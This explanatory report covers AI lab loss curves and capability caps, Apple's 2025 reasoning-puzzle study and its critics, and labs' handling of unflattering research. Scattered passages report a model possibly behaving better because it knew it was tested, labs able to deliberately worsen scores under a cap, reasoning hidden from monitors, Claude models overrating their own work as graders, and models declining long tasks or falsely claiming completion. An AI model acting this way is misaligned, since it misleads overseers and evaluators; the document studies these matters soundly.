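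Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of Anthropic's and OpenAI's loss curves are comparable, because each lab used its own text and units. Anthropic's much lower numbers therefore don't show that its models are better. Anthropic's loss, counting its unreleased models, fell about twice as fast between April and November 2026 as over the previous three years. OpenAI's acceleration was much larger, which fits gw's suggestion that OpenAI was partly catching up.

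Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to using it alone as a limit, because it misses everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. To show this, he compared loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, an overall measure of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch and Google DeepMind, describes the method behind the index, which puts results from many benchmarks on a single scale so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Google DeepMind, whose own models appear in such comparisons, paid for the work.

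| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If the labs had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text, while o3 had gained far more from reinforcement learning. A limit of 140 on the index would instead have ruled out o1 and o3 but allowed GPT-4.5. Kaplan concluded, in a line Faisal quotes, that a model's loss indicates the least it can probably do, but not the most.

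Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 132.9 and then to 140.5.

Kaplan also warned that labs could make their loss look worse without weakening their products. A company normally wants its model to score well, but under a cap it would want a score just bad enough to stay within the limit. It might change how it winds down pretraining, or add another training goal besides predicting the next token. Customers don't buy low loss, so the company would lose almost no business. To fake a poor score on the index, it would have to either make its product worse or tell a lie that an auditor might catch. Ivanov gives an extreme example of how poorly loss can track ability. A model that never wrote the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, but it could otherwise be extremely capable.

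Kaplan's remaining objection was about safety. If a cap stopped labs from improving pretraining, they might rely more on reinforcement learning, which can strengthen bad behaviour if a task rewards the wrong thing. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports evidence that faulty tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

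In Anthropic's automated safety tests, its larger models misbehaved less. Scores, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan called this preliminary, because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested and might have behaved better for that reason. He also acknowledged that stronger pretraining has a drawback, because it lets models do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it. On balance, he thought capping pretraining without limiting reinforcement learning would be riskier.

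Ivanov's study suggests that a loss cap could still slow progress. He found that models with the same loss gained 6.9 points a year on Epoch's index, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. At that rate, freezing loss would cut progress to about half its original speed, with a range of 35% to 75%. Labs under a real cap would put more effort into reinforcement learning than the developers of these models did, so the slowdown could be smaller.

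Kaplan proposed keeping loss as an early warning and adding three other measures: overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### What each measure would constrain

OpenAI's recent gains have come largely from pretraining, so a cap on loss would stop it from building on them, though it could still improve its existing models through reinforcement learning. The cap would also constrain Anthropic, whose models' loss has kept falling. The companies' published curves use different units, so nobody can tell from them which company would reach a shared limit first.

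Anthropic would probably be the first lab to reach a cap on the index. On Anthropic's version, Fable 5.2 scores 179.4 and its November model 186.3, compared with 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, but Anthropic had no score for OpenAI's unreleased model. It also tested Claude in its best internal setup and OpenAI's models in their public one, which could have widened Claude's lead. According to notes on Anthropic's model card, on a page titled *Epoch AI*, most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's version are internal, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch's public ones. Labs could hardly adopt a shared limit based on Anthropic's version, because only Anthropic can run it.

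If Anthropic is ahead, the measure Kaplan favours would restrict his own company before OpenAI. His proposal is therefore hard to dismiss as an attempt to hold back a rival, but a published lead on the index would also be good advertising for Anthropic.

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed information that labs usually keep secret. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought that shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. Mowshowitz noted that the curve revealed how little OpenAI's pretraining had improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anthropic revealed three unreleased models and roughly when it had them.

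Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on the same day that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. According to 机器之心, California's and New York's AI laws use that number to identify frontier models, so a rule based on computing alone could miss some of the most capable ones. Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold ten times lower, which would cover more of its own models, and McCandlish's disclosure supports that request.

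Publishing also had commercial benefits. Both labs told customers and investors that they had stronger models than the ones on sale, and Anthropic did so less than six weeks after publishing its prospectus. Outsiders still can't check the curves because they lack OpenAI's private code and the unreleased models. Kaplan suggested that outside evaluators working inside the labs could verify such figures.

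### Grading real work by hand

Loss and the index both leave out much of what an employer would want to know. For a more direct test, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded their output by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. It published the results on 17 November 2026 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's own index. OpenAI had funded Epoch's work on FrontierMath, but Epoch still published a result that put OpenAI's model 17 points behind its main rival. The tasks came from one organisation, so the gap might be smaller or reversed in another line of work.

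Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, but on research tasks they tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and have trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a company that used them as graders would probably have overrated the models' work.

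## Apple's 2025 study of reasoning models and the argument over its motives

Labs have a commercial interest in tests that their models pass, but a company that trails them can benefit from showing where those models fail. In June 2025, a team at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a limitation study, meaning research on what AI models fail to do or do unreliably. The team tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long working, or "thinking", before they answer. *The Illusion of Thinking* reported that leading reasoning models could solve small puzzles but failed almost completely on larger versions of the same ones. People argued about whether the experiments were sound and why Apple had published them.

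### Four puzzles

The researchers distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks because models may have seen the answers in training. One clue came from the AIME, an American competition for school students. People did better on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, so the 2025 questions were probably easier, yet models did worse on them. Puzzles also let the team raise the difficulty in small steps without changing the rules. They chose four:

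- **Tower of Hanoi.** A stack of n disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping.** A row has n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right and one gap between them. The two colours must swap sides by sliding into the gap or jumping over one checker of the other colour, and no checker may move backwards. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
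- **River Crossing.** A group of n actors and their n agents must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World.** The player rearranges stacks of blocks into a target stack, moving only the top block of any stack.

To move n disks in the Tower of Hanoi, a player has to move the n − 1 smaller ones out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Five disks need 31 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

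The team tested Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and made the same comparison between two models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, R1 and V3. They also ran some of the tests on OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller relative of R1. They analysed 25 answers per model at each puzzle size. The models could not run code or use other tools, and software checked every move. A solution could be longer than necessary, but a single illegal move made the answer wrong.

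### Collapse and falling effort

The results differed across three levels of puzzle difficulty. On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. Both kinds of model scored about zero on the hardest puzzles.

With reasoning switched on, Claude was nearly perfect at Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight. The eight-disk puzzle takes 255 moves, and the first illegal move usually came early, 40 to 50 moves in. River Crossing with three pairs takes only 11 crossings, and Claude typically went wrong by the fourth.

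Shojaee and colleagues highlighted two odd results. First, as the puzzles got harder, models wrote out more reasoning until they neared the point where their accuracy collapsed. They then began to write less, even though most had plenty of tokens left. This effect was greatest in o3-mini. Second, telling the models how to solve a puzzle didn't help much. When the researchers supplied the standard method for the Tower of Hanoi, the models still failed at about the same puzzle size. The result was the same with checkers, but that method was to try possible moves and back out of dead ends, which left the models to do most of the searching.

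The team concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". But a small, constant error rate can also make accuracy collapse as puzzles get larger, without any sudden loss of ability. If a model got each Tower of Hanoi move right 99% of the time, regardless of the number of disks, it would finish the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the seven-disk puzzle 28%, the eight-disk puzzle 8% and the nine-disk puzzle less than 1%.

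A steady error rate doesn't explain all the results, though. It would put the first mistake at roughly the same move regardless of the number of disks, but Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks even though it had got past move 100 with ten. It also doesn't explain why a model fails so early in an 11-step river crossing.

### Problems with the tests

Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the evaluator METR, reran the Hanoi test and described the results in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning* (2025). From nine disks upwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that a full list would take too many tokens, gave the correct general method, and then printed a wrong list without working through it. Claude Opus 4, a newer model, wrote that the ten-disk version was "extremely tedious and error prone" and regularly refused to try. Chan took giving up on the long list as a sign of good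 judgment. If models were doing this, it would explain why they wrote less working on the larger puzzles.

Some of the puzzles were impossible to complete. Each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000. Claude and the DeepSeek models had a limit of 64,000 tokens. Chan pointed out that no model in the study could have fitted the answer for 15 or 20 disks into its memory. River Crossing had a worse problem, because the boat held only three people for four or more pairs, and the puzzle has no solution with that boat for six or more pairs.

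| Objection | Results it explains | Results it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| The answer exceeds the output limit | Hanoi with 13 or more disks | Failure at eight disks, where the list takes about 2,550 tokens |
| Models decline to write out long lists | Falling effort, and many failures from nine disks up | Illegal moves at seven and eight disks |
| The crossing has no solution | River Crossing with six or more pairs | Failure with three pairs |
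| Small errors add up | The sharp drop in accuracy | Early mistakes in short puzzles |

These objections undermine much of the study, but not all of it. Chan found the work sloppy but "not an unusually bad ML paper", and blamed the people who had hyped it more than the researchers. In the study's favour, Chan also found that models did much better at the three-pair river crossing when the prompt used one of the puzzle's familiar names, such as "missionaries and cannibals", than when it described actors and agents. This suggests that the models were partly remembering a solution.

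### A joke that people took for a rebuttal

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) was the most widely shared reply. Alex Lawsen, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, supplied the main idea and ran a few tests, and Anthropic's Claude Opus did most of the writing. The paper at first listed "C. Opus" as an author, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Did Apple researchers overstate “The Illusion of Thinking” in reasoning models* (2025). Lawsen later took the name off because the preprint site does not allow AI authors.

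9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple’s LLM ‘reasoning collapse’ study* (2025) called Lawsen's paper a "detailed rebuttal". Lawsen then explained that it was a joke. Kellogg's *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral* (2025) quotes Lawsen on hearing from a researcher that this "obvious satire" was about as good as many real conference submissions: "That's when I realised I'd messed up." Kellogg added that the joke pointed out real problems with Apple's paper, including the unsolvable puzzle.

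"The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking" also contained a mistake that made its case look stronger than it was. The first version assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step, which would make them run out of tokens at about seven disks, almost exactly where Apple's team saw the collapse. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. With the correction, the limit rises to 12 or 13 disks, and Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before it. He then attributed the collapse to models stopping before they had to, which fits what Chan saw from nine disks upwards but not the illegal moves at eight.

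Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the attempts succeeded, though there were too few for firm statistics. The test shows that the models knew the method, but Apple's team had asked whether they could carry it out. The models had also probably seen Hanoi programs many times in training, since writing one is a standard exercise.

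Calling the rebuttal a joke doesn't settle whether its points were right. Six pairs can't cross the river in a boat that holds three, and that is true whether a person or a model wrote it. Critics could easily have dismissed the rebuttal because of its motive, since an Anthropic model helped write this defence of Anthropic's models, and a co-founder of Lawsen's employer is married to Anthropic's president.

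### The researchers' defence

Shojaee and colleagues revised the paper and added answers to their critics. They removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and river crossings with six or more pairs. They kept their main conclusion because the models had failed on smaller puzzles and made their first mistakes long before running out of space.

The researchers also tested whether randomness caused the failures. Language models normally choose each token with some randomness, so a long answer gives them many chances to pick a bad one. With randomness on, DeepSeek-R1 had solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. When the researchers turned it off, the model still collapsed at eight disks. This rules out random choice as the main cause, but not mistakes that the model makes consistently.

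Critics asked why the models couldn't write a program instead. Apple's team compared this to a student complaining about doing integration by hand in an exam because software can do it instantly, when the teacher already has the answer and wants to know what the student understands. Before the revision, Chan had argued that a person faced with 1,023 moves would also write a script, and that products such as ChatGPT come with tools for running code. Customers mostly care about what a model can do with its tools, so Chan's question matters more for judging progress toward AGI. Apple's is more useful for learning how reliably a model can follow a long chain of steps.

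Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, was the paper's most prominent defender. He wrote in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, "What the Apple paper said still looks to be basically correct." He presented the paper as support for his "decades-long critique" of neural networks. Agreement from a famous company was good for his reputation, but he had been making that critique since 1998.

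### Later tests

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) at the Spanish National Research Council repeated two of the experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time to get around the output limit, and gave the model the new position after each batch. The model still failed consistently at about eight disks. When two copies of the model worked together, they began to struggle at four disks and often cycled through legal moves without making progress.

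In River Crossing, by contrast, the model reliably solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs once the team used only solvable versions. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a boat for three. With 100 pairs, a boat for four makes the puzzle easy, because one actor and agent can ferry the other 99 pairs over one pair at a time. That takes 197 crossings but hardly any planning. A longer solution therefore doesn't always mean a harder puzzle, which weakens any conclusion based on size alone. Google's charitable arm helped fund this work, but the researchers state that it had no role in the research. Despite this funding, they reported that Google's model failed at Hanoi.

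Other researchers designed their tests to address the objections. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) used only the Tower of Hanoi, which always has a solution, and went up to eight disks, where Apple's team had reported an almost complete collapse. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a failure by a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the seven-disk puzzle. The model made 22 correct moves, then put disk 5 on top of the smaller disk 3. At move 63 its output said the puzzle was finished, although solving it takes at least 127 moves.

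In November 2025, a team mostly from Cognizant, a company that sells AI services, solved Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a model make one move per request and gave it only the information it needed for that move. Their software requested each move repeatedly until one answer led the others by a set number of votes, and discarded badly formatted answers. If each vote is right 99% of the time and the wrong votes all go to the same move, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle, and a lead of four gives 99%. Cognizant had an interest in showing that such systems work, but a computer can check a list of Hanoi moves in seconds.

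Voting fails if a model keeps making the same mistake. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found this problem in Checker Jumping, where models got most moves right but repeated the same errors on a few hard ones. Letting the model look eight moves ahead at those points helped a lot. With this method, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers on each side, which take 323 moves. Apple's team had seen models collapse with four on each side. The comparison favors GPT-5.2 because its prompt included the best strategy and software guided it one step at a time.

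*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) still reported abrupt collapses in accuracy. It tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle, among them Hanoi, checkers and river crossings. The paper treated a sudden drop in accuracy as a sign that models were relying on shortcuts, on the grounds that real reasoning should fail gradually. Its own formula for long puzzles undermines this inference. The formula multiplies the chances of getting each move right, as in the 99% example, so it predicts a sudden drop even for a model that applies the correct method with occasional slips.

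Nobody seems to have published a test of Apple's puzzles on the leading models of late 2026, but those models still have trouble with some other kinds of long task. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which uses lengthy command-line jobs, ranked GPT-6 Astra first overall, and GPT-5.6 Sol came second with only 32 of 77 tasks completed. Apple's narrower finding, that models make mistakes when they carry out long procedures by themselves, has therefore held up fairly well. The suggestion of a fundamental barrier to general reasoning has not held up, because an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which takes far more reasoning than Apple's disk-moving puzzle.

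### What the headlines claimed

Much of the coverage went further than the researchers had. MacRumors' story, *Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before WWDC* (2025), reported limitations suggesting that the models "aren't truly reasoning at all". Dellibarda Varela and colleagues cite an opinion piece by Marcus in The Guardian and a column in The Wall Street Journal as examples of the coverage. VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not* reported that many people on X took the paper as an admission that language models were still "glorified autocomplete engines".

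| What people read | What the researchers reported |
|---|---|
| Models "aren't truly reasoning at all" (MacRumors) | Reasoning models beat ordinary ones at medium difficulty, then failed on larger puzzles |
| "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do" (The Guardian) | No test of children or adults on the puzzles |
| "Why Superintelligent AI Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon" (The Wall Street Journal) | No forecast, though they thought current approaches "may" be meeting barriers |

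The researchers also warned that their puzzles were "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks", but they share responsibility with journalists for the broader claims because they titled the paper *The Illusion of Thinking*. Dubach, in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, noted that people widely took it as showing that reasoning models don't "actually" reason, a reading that matches the title but goes further than the experiments. Willison (2025), in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, was less impressed and saw it as a more thorough version of the many trick questions that expose models' failings.

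Shojaee and colleagues toned down some of their wording in the revision. The June text described accuracy as "ultimately collapsing to zero", which they changed to "near-zero". They also cut the words "crucial" and "true" from the abstract on Apple's website, which had raised "crucial questions" about the models' "true reasoning capabilities".

### The strategic reading

A strategic reading treats a finding as serving its publisher's commercial or political interests. For Apple's paper, that reading began with the company's reputation for being behind in AI. If customers and investors came to believe that reasoning models were an illusion, Apple's lag would seem to matter less. Fudzilla's *Apple’s AI paper gets push-back from other boffins* (2025) made the connection with some relish, noting that the paper appeared while Apple had to explain why it alone among the major technology companies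 "could not develop a working AI product".

Apple published the paper just before WWDC, its annual developer conference, which added to the suspicion. MacRumors called the timing "notable" and cited a Bloomberg report that Apple would play down AI at the event in favour of new software designs and features. All the main models in the study also came from other companies.

Apple did have something to gain. But no memo or testimony seems to have surfaced showing that anyone at the company commissioned the paper or timed its release for that reason, and each of the suspicious facts has another possible explanation.

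The deadline for full papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, was 15 May 2025. The paper's reference list shows that the researchers looked up competition results that day, so they were probably finishing a submission. Researchers often put their papers online in the weeks after a deadline. This explains why the paper was ready by June, but Apple could still have picked the exact week to release it.

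Some invented numbers illustrate how much the timing should count. Suppose the paper was equally likely to come out in any of the eight weeks after the deadline if nobody planned the timing, and certain to come out in the week before WWDC if somebody did. Its release that week would then multiply the odds of a plan by eight. A reader who had thought a plan 5% likely should raise that to about 30%, which is grounds for suspicion but far from proof.

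Four of the six researchers had published another limitation study, *GSM-Symbolic*, in October 2024. They changed the names and numbers in school mathematics problems and found that models' accuracy varied from one version to another. Adding a clause that seemed relevant but made no difference to the answer lowered accuracy by up to 65%. The team was therefore looking for weaknesses in language models eight months before WWDC, so it is unlikely that anyone invented the project for the conference. Apple may still have cared about the results, since a company behind its rivals might be especially happy to employ researchers who find fault with the leading technology.

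Parshin Shojaee, the first author, did the work during an internship at Apple and shared equal credit with Iman Mirzadeh. An intern would be an odd choice to lead a corporate campaign, and has a strong personal reason to publish something striking. But the other authors were Apple employees, so the internship is weak evidence of what the company wanted. Some readers used the internship to belittle the paper. ArnoldIT's *Professor Marcus, You Missed One Point about the Apple Reasoning Paper* (2025), for example, used the phrase "intern-fueled".

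Apple's team used Claude and DeepSeek's models for most of the experiments because it wanted to examine models' working as well as their answers, and OpenAI's models did not show their working. Apple had no comparable reasoning model on sale.

Apple's later publications don't look like a campaign either. Pushkin and Abbé, who list both Apple and the Swiss university EPFL as affiliations, concluded that models often fail at carrying out a plan rather than at making one. That conclusion is more favorable to Apple's rivals than the 2025 paper was. They cite Lawsen's joke paper in support, as if it were ordinary research.

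These explanations make ordinary academic motives more likely than a plan to distract from Apple's conference, though Apple may still have been pleased with the attention.

### If a university had published it

All of the technical objections would stand if the same paper had come from a university. The token limit would still apply, Claude would still refuse to write out long lists, and the river-crossing puzzle would still be unsolvable with six pairs. The failures at eight disks would also stand, since the Spanish team reproduced them at a public research body with a different company's model. Only the argument about Apple's strategic motives would disappear, and as a reason to call the findings false, it was a circumstantial ad hominem.

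Chan found the problems by rerunning a test, reading what the models wrote and checking whether the puzzles had solutions, none of which depended on Apple's motives. The impossible crossings made other companies' models look worse, as a biased researcher might have wanted. But the team printed the boat's size in the paper, where anyone could spot the mistake, and someone trying to mislead readers would have taken more care to hide it.

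Apple's interests are a better reason to ask about choices the paper doesn't fully explain. Readers can check every move in a solution, but they can't tell whether the team tried other puzzles and left them out, or why it kept the boat at three people as the groups grew. The boat's size mattered a great deal, since the Spanish team found that one more seat made even the largest crossings easy.

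## What AI labs publish and hold back about their own models' weaknesses

Apple's researchers tested models that other companies sell. When a lab tests its own models, its managers also decide whether to publish the results. Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't see what the lab learned from unreleased ones, or which experiments it ran and dropped.

### From experiment to publication

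Suppose a researcher at a lab suspects that its chatbot gives worse medical advice to people who write poor English. To find out, she needs computing power and permission to read customers' conversations, and a manager can refuse either. If she gets both, she has to decide what counts as bad advice and how large a gap would matter. Lawyers, press officers and senior managers may then review her draft, and they can reject it, delay it for six months or ask for a milder summary. Even if the paper comes out, the company can leave it out of its announcements.

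Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) that technology companies can slant the public record without faking any data. This is hardest to detect when the research never happens. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents and alleged that company lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children using virtual-reality headsets, and that Meta had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have protected children's privacy.

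Researchers can also apply a looser standard to good news than to bad. They usually report a p-value, the chance of seeing an effect at least as large as theirs if there were no real effect. In one study, Meta's researchers counted gains in well-being as significant if p was below 0.1. In a collaboration on the 2020 US election, people who stopped using the platform voted for Trump 2.6% less. The p-value was 0.015, but it rose to 0.076 after the team corrected for having tested many outcomes, so they did not count the effect as significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that it would have passed the test Meta used for well-being. The correction was good practice, but Meta's researchers did not hold the company's good news to the same standard.

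### Accounts of suppressed findings

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. It spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the report as describing a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One said they could not imagine DeepMind releasing "the transformer papers" today. Google researchers published the transformer design in 2017, and most large language models are built on it, including OpenAI's GPT models.

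An embargo on new techniques protects trade secrets, and most companies do something similar. The allegation that DeepMind withheld research on models' weaknesses is more serious. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said DeepMind had held back work in which Google's models performed worse, as well as work that exposed flaws in OpenAI's. Publishing the flaws in OpenAI's models could have made Google look better by comparison, but a lab might hold back such work for fear that its rival would respond by publishing flaws in the lab's own models.

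According to joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind answered that its rules prevent wasted effort by telling researchers early what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year. That number doesn't settle the complaint, because a lab could publish hundreds of papers and still hold back the few that would embarrass it.

A lab can also delay reporting a model's weaknesses until after people have started using it. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and said it beat competitors by "meaningful margins" on industry benchmarks. Fortune (2025) reported that the model card, Google's name for a system card, came three weeks later and was only six pages long. Until then, customers had Google's benchmark claims without its safety results. Google had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks, and British lawmakers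 accused it of a breach of trust. Google said it was meeting its commitments.

In December 2025, WIRED published similar allegations about OpenAI. According to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, four people told the magazine that the company had become more guarded about research on how AI could harm the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team. Tom Cunningham, who left the team, had concluded that it was becoming difficult to publish high-quality research, and said the team felt a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. He now works at METR, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that Miles Brundage,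 who led OpenAI's policy research until October 2024, also complained when he left that publishing had become hard.

OpenAI replied that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society, according to Briefly's summary of the WIRED story. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had urged the company to act as a responsible leader and take charge of outcomes. That is a reasonable aim for a company, but a research team that has to help produce good outcomes may find it awkward to report bad ones. The accounts come from people who were unhappy with OpenAI, and they don't show how often the company rejected papers because of their findings.

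OpenAI has since published some unwelcome economic results. Fortune (2026) found in August that an OpenAI report on business customers showed no correlation between a company's use of AI and its revenue per employee, a result Fortune described as "buried". A graph on page 26 showed that total use by businesses had barely grown from October to December 2025. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, promoted the report on LinkedIn by saying that early-career employees use AI the most. A prospective investor who read only her post would have missed the results most relevant to OpenAI's sales.

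The public rarely sees how a company reworded a finding, but METR read both versions of one Anthropic report. In the public version, from August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a great deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding a factor of two "seems plausible". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

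The public sentence was defensible, but it turned an uncertain estimate into a firm denial. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and investors might have liked the higher number, but the lower one suited a company that wanted to show it had the risks under control. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

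### How sponsorship changes drug research

These accounts show that suppression probably happens, but not how much it distorts the overall record. Medicine has much better measurements. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence. Each paper compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors.

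| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The treatment appears to work | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| The overall conclusion favours the treatment | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| The results on harms favour the treatment | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| The conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. The figure for harms is too uncertain to show a difference. The conclusions of sponsored studies were also less likely to match their results, so readers of medical papers have good reason to look at the data before the summary.

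The usual quality checks did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies scored about as well as the others on most of them and better on blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received the treatment. A well-run trial can still favour its sponsor, for example by comparing a new drug with a weak dose of an old one, and a company can leave its failed trials unpublished. Manufacturers might also simply sponsor trials of more promising drugs.

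How much readers should discount a sponsored study depends on why sponsored studies are favourable more often. Suppose half of all treatments work, and an independent study is favourable for 80% of those that work and 20% of those that don't. A favourable independent result then raises the probability that a treatment works from 50% to 80%. If sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to be favourable, 63.5% of them would be, compared with 50% of independent studies. If all the extra favourable results came from treatments that don't work, 47% of those treatments would get a favourable study, and a favourable sponsored result would raise the probability only to 63%. If the extra results came from companies choosing better drugs to test, readers would not need to discount a favourable result at all.

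### Why AI may not follow the same pattern

No one seems to have made a similar count of studies of AI models, and the drug figures may not apply to them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give reasons to expect the problem to be worse in technology. Outside scientists can run drug trials, but social media companies hold most of the data on how their products affect people. Their staff usually sign confidentiality agreements and need approval to publish. These companies also study their users as part of everyday business, so they are more likely than drug makers to discover a harm by accident and then have a reason to hide it.

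Companies can influence outside research as well. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe "industrial selection", in which a company funds scientists whose views already suit it and then doesn't interfere with their work. The scientists are sincere, but the money helps them publish more and get better jobs. Companies can also pay for good research on other causes of a problem, as Coca-Cola did with studies that linked obesity to lack of exercise.

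Released language models are easier to examine than a social network because anyone can buy access and test them, usually for far less than a drug trial costs. Chan didn't need permission to rerun Apple's Tower of Hanoi puzzle. A lab therefore gains little from hiding a flaw that users will soon find, and more from hiding results about its internal models, safety monitoring or customers.

The drug comparison also holds only if the sponsor's preferred result is clear. A drug maker wants its trial to show that the drug works and is safe, but an AI lab might welcome proof that its model is dangerously capable if that impresses investors or wins support for a law it favours. Any count of "favourable" AI studies would therefore depend on a judgement about which result the lab wanted.

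### Unflattering results the labs chose to publish

Labs do publish weaknesses in their own models. In September 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech explained in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* why models state false things with confidence. Part of their explanation was that most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores better than one that admits ignorance. OpenAI illustrated this with two of its own models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

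| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini (newer) | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, beats GPT-5-thinking-mini on the usual measure even though it gives false answers almost three times as often. The researchers proposed deducting points for wrong answers. If a test tells models to answer only when they are more than 75% sure, a wrong answer should lose three points, so that a guess with a 75% chance of being right gains nothing on average. Under this rule, GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −56 on 100 questions and o4-mini would score −201.

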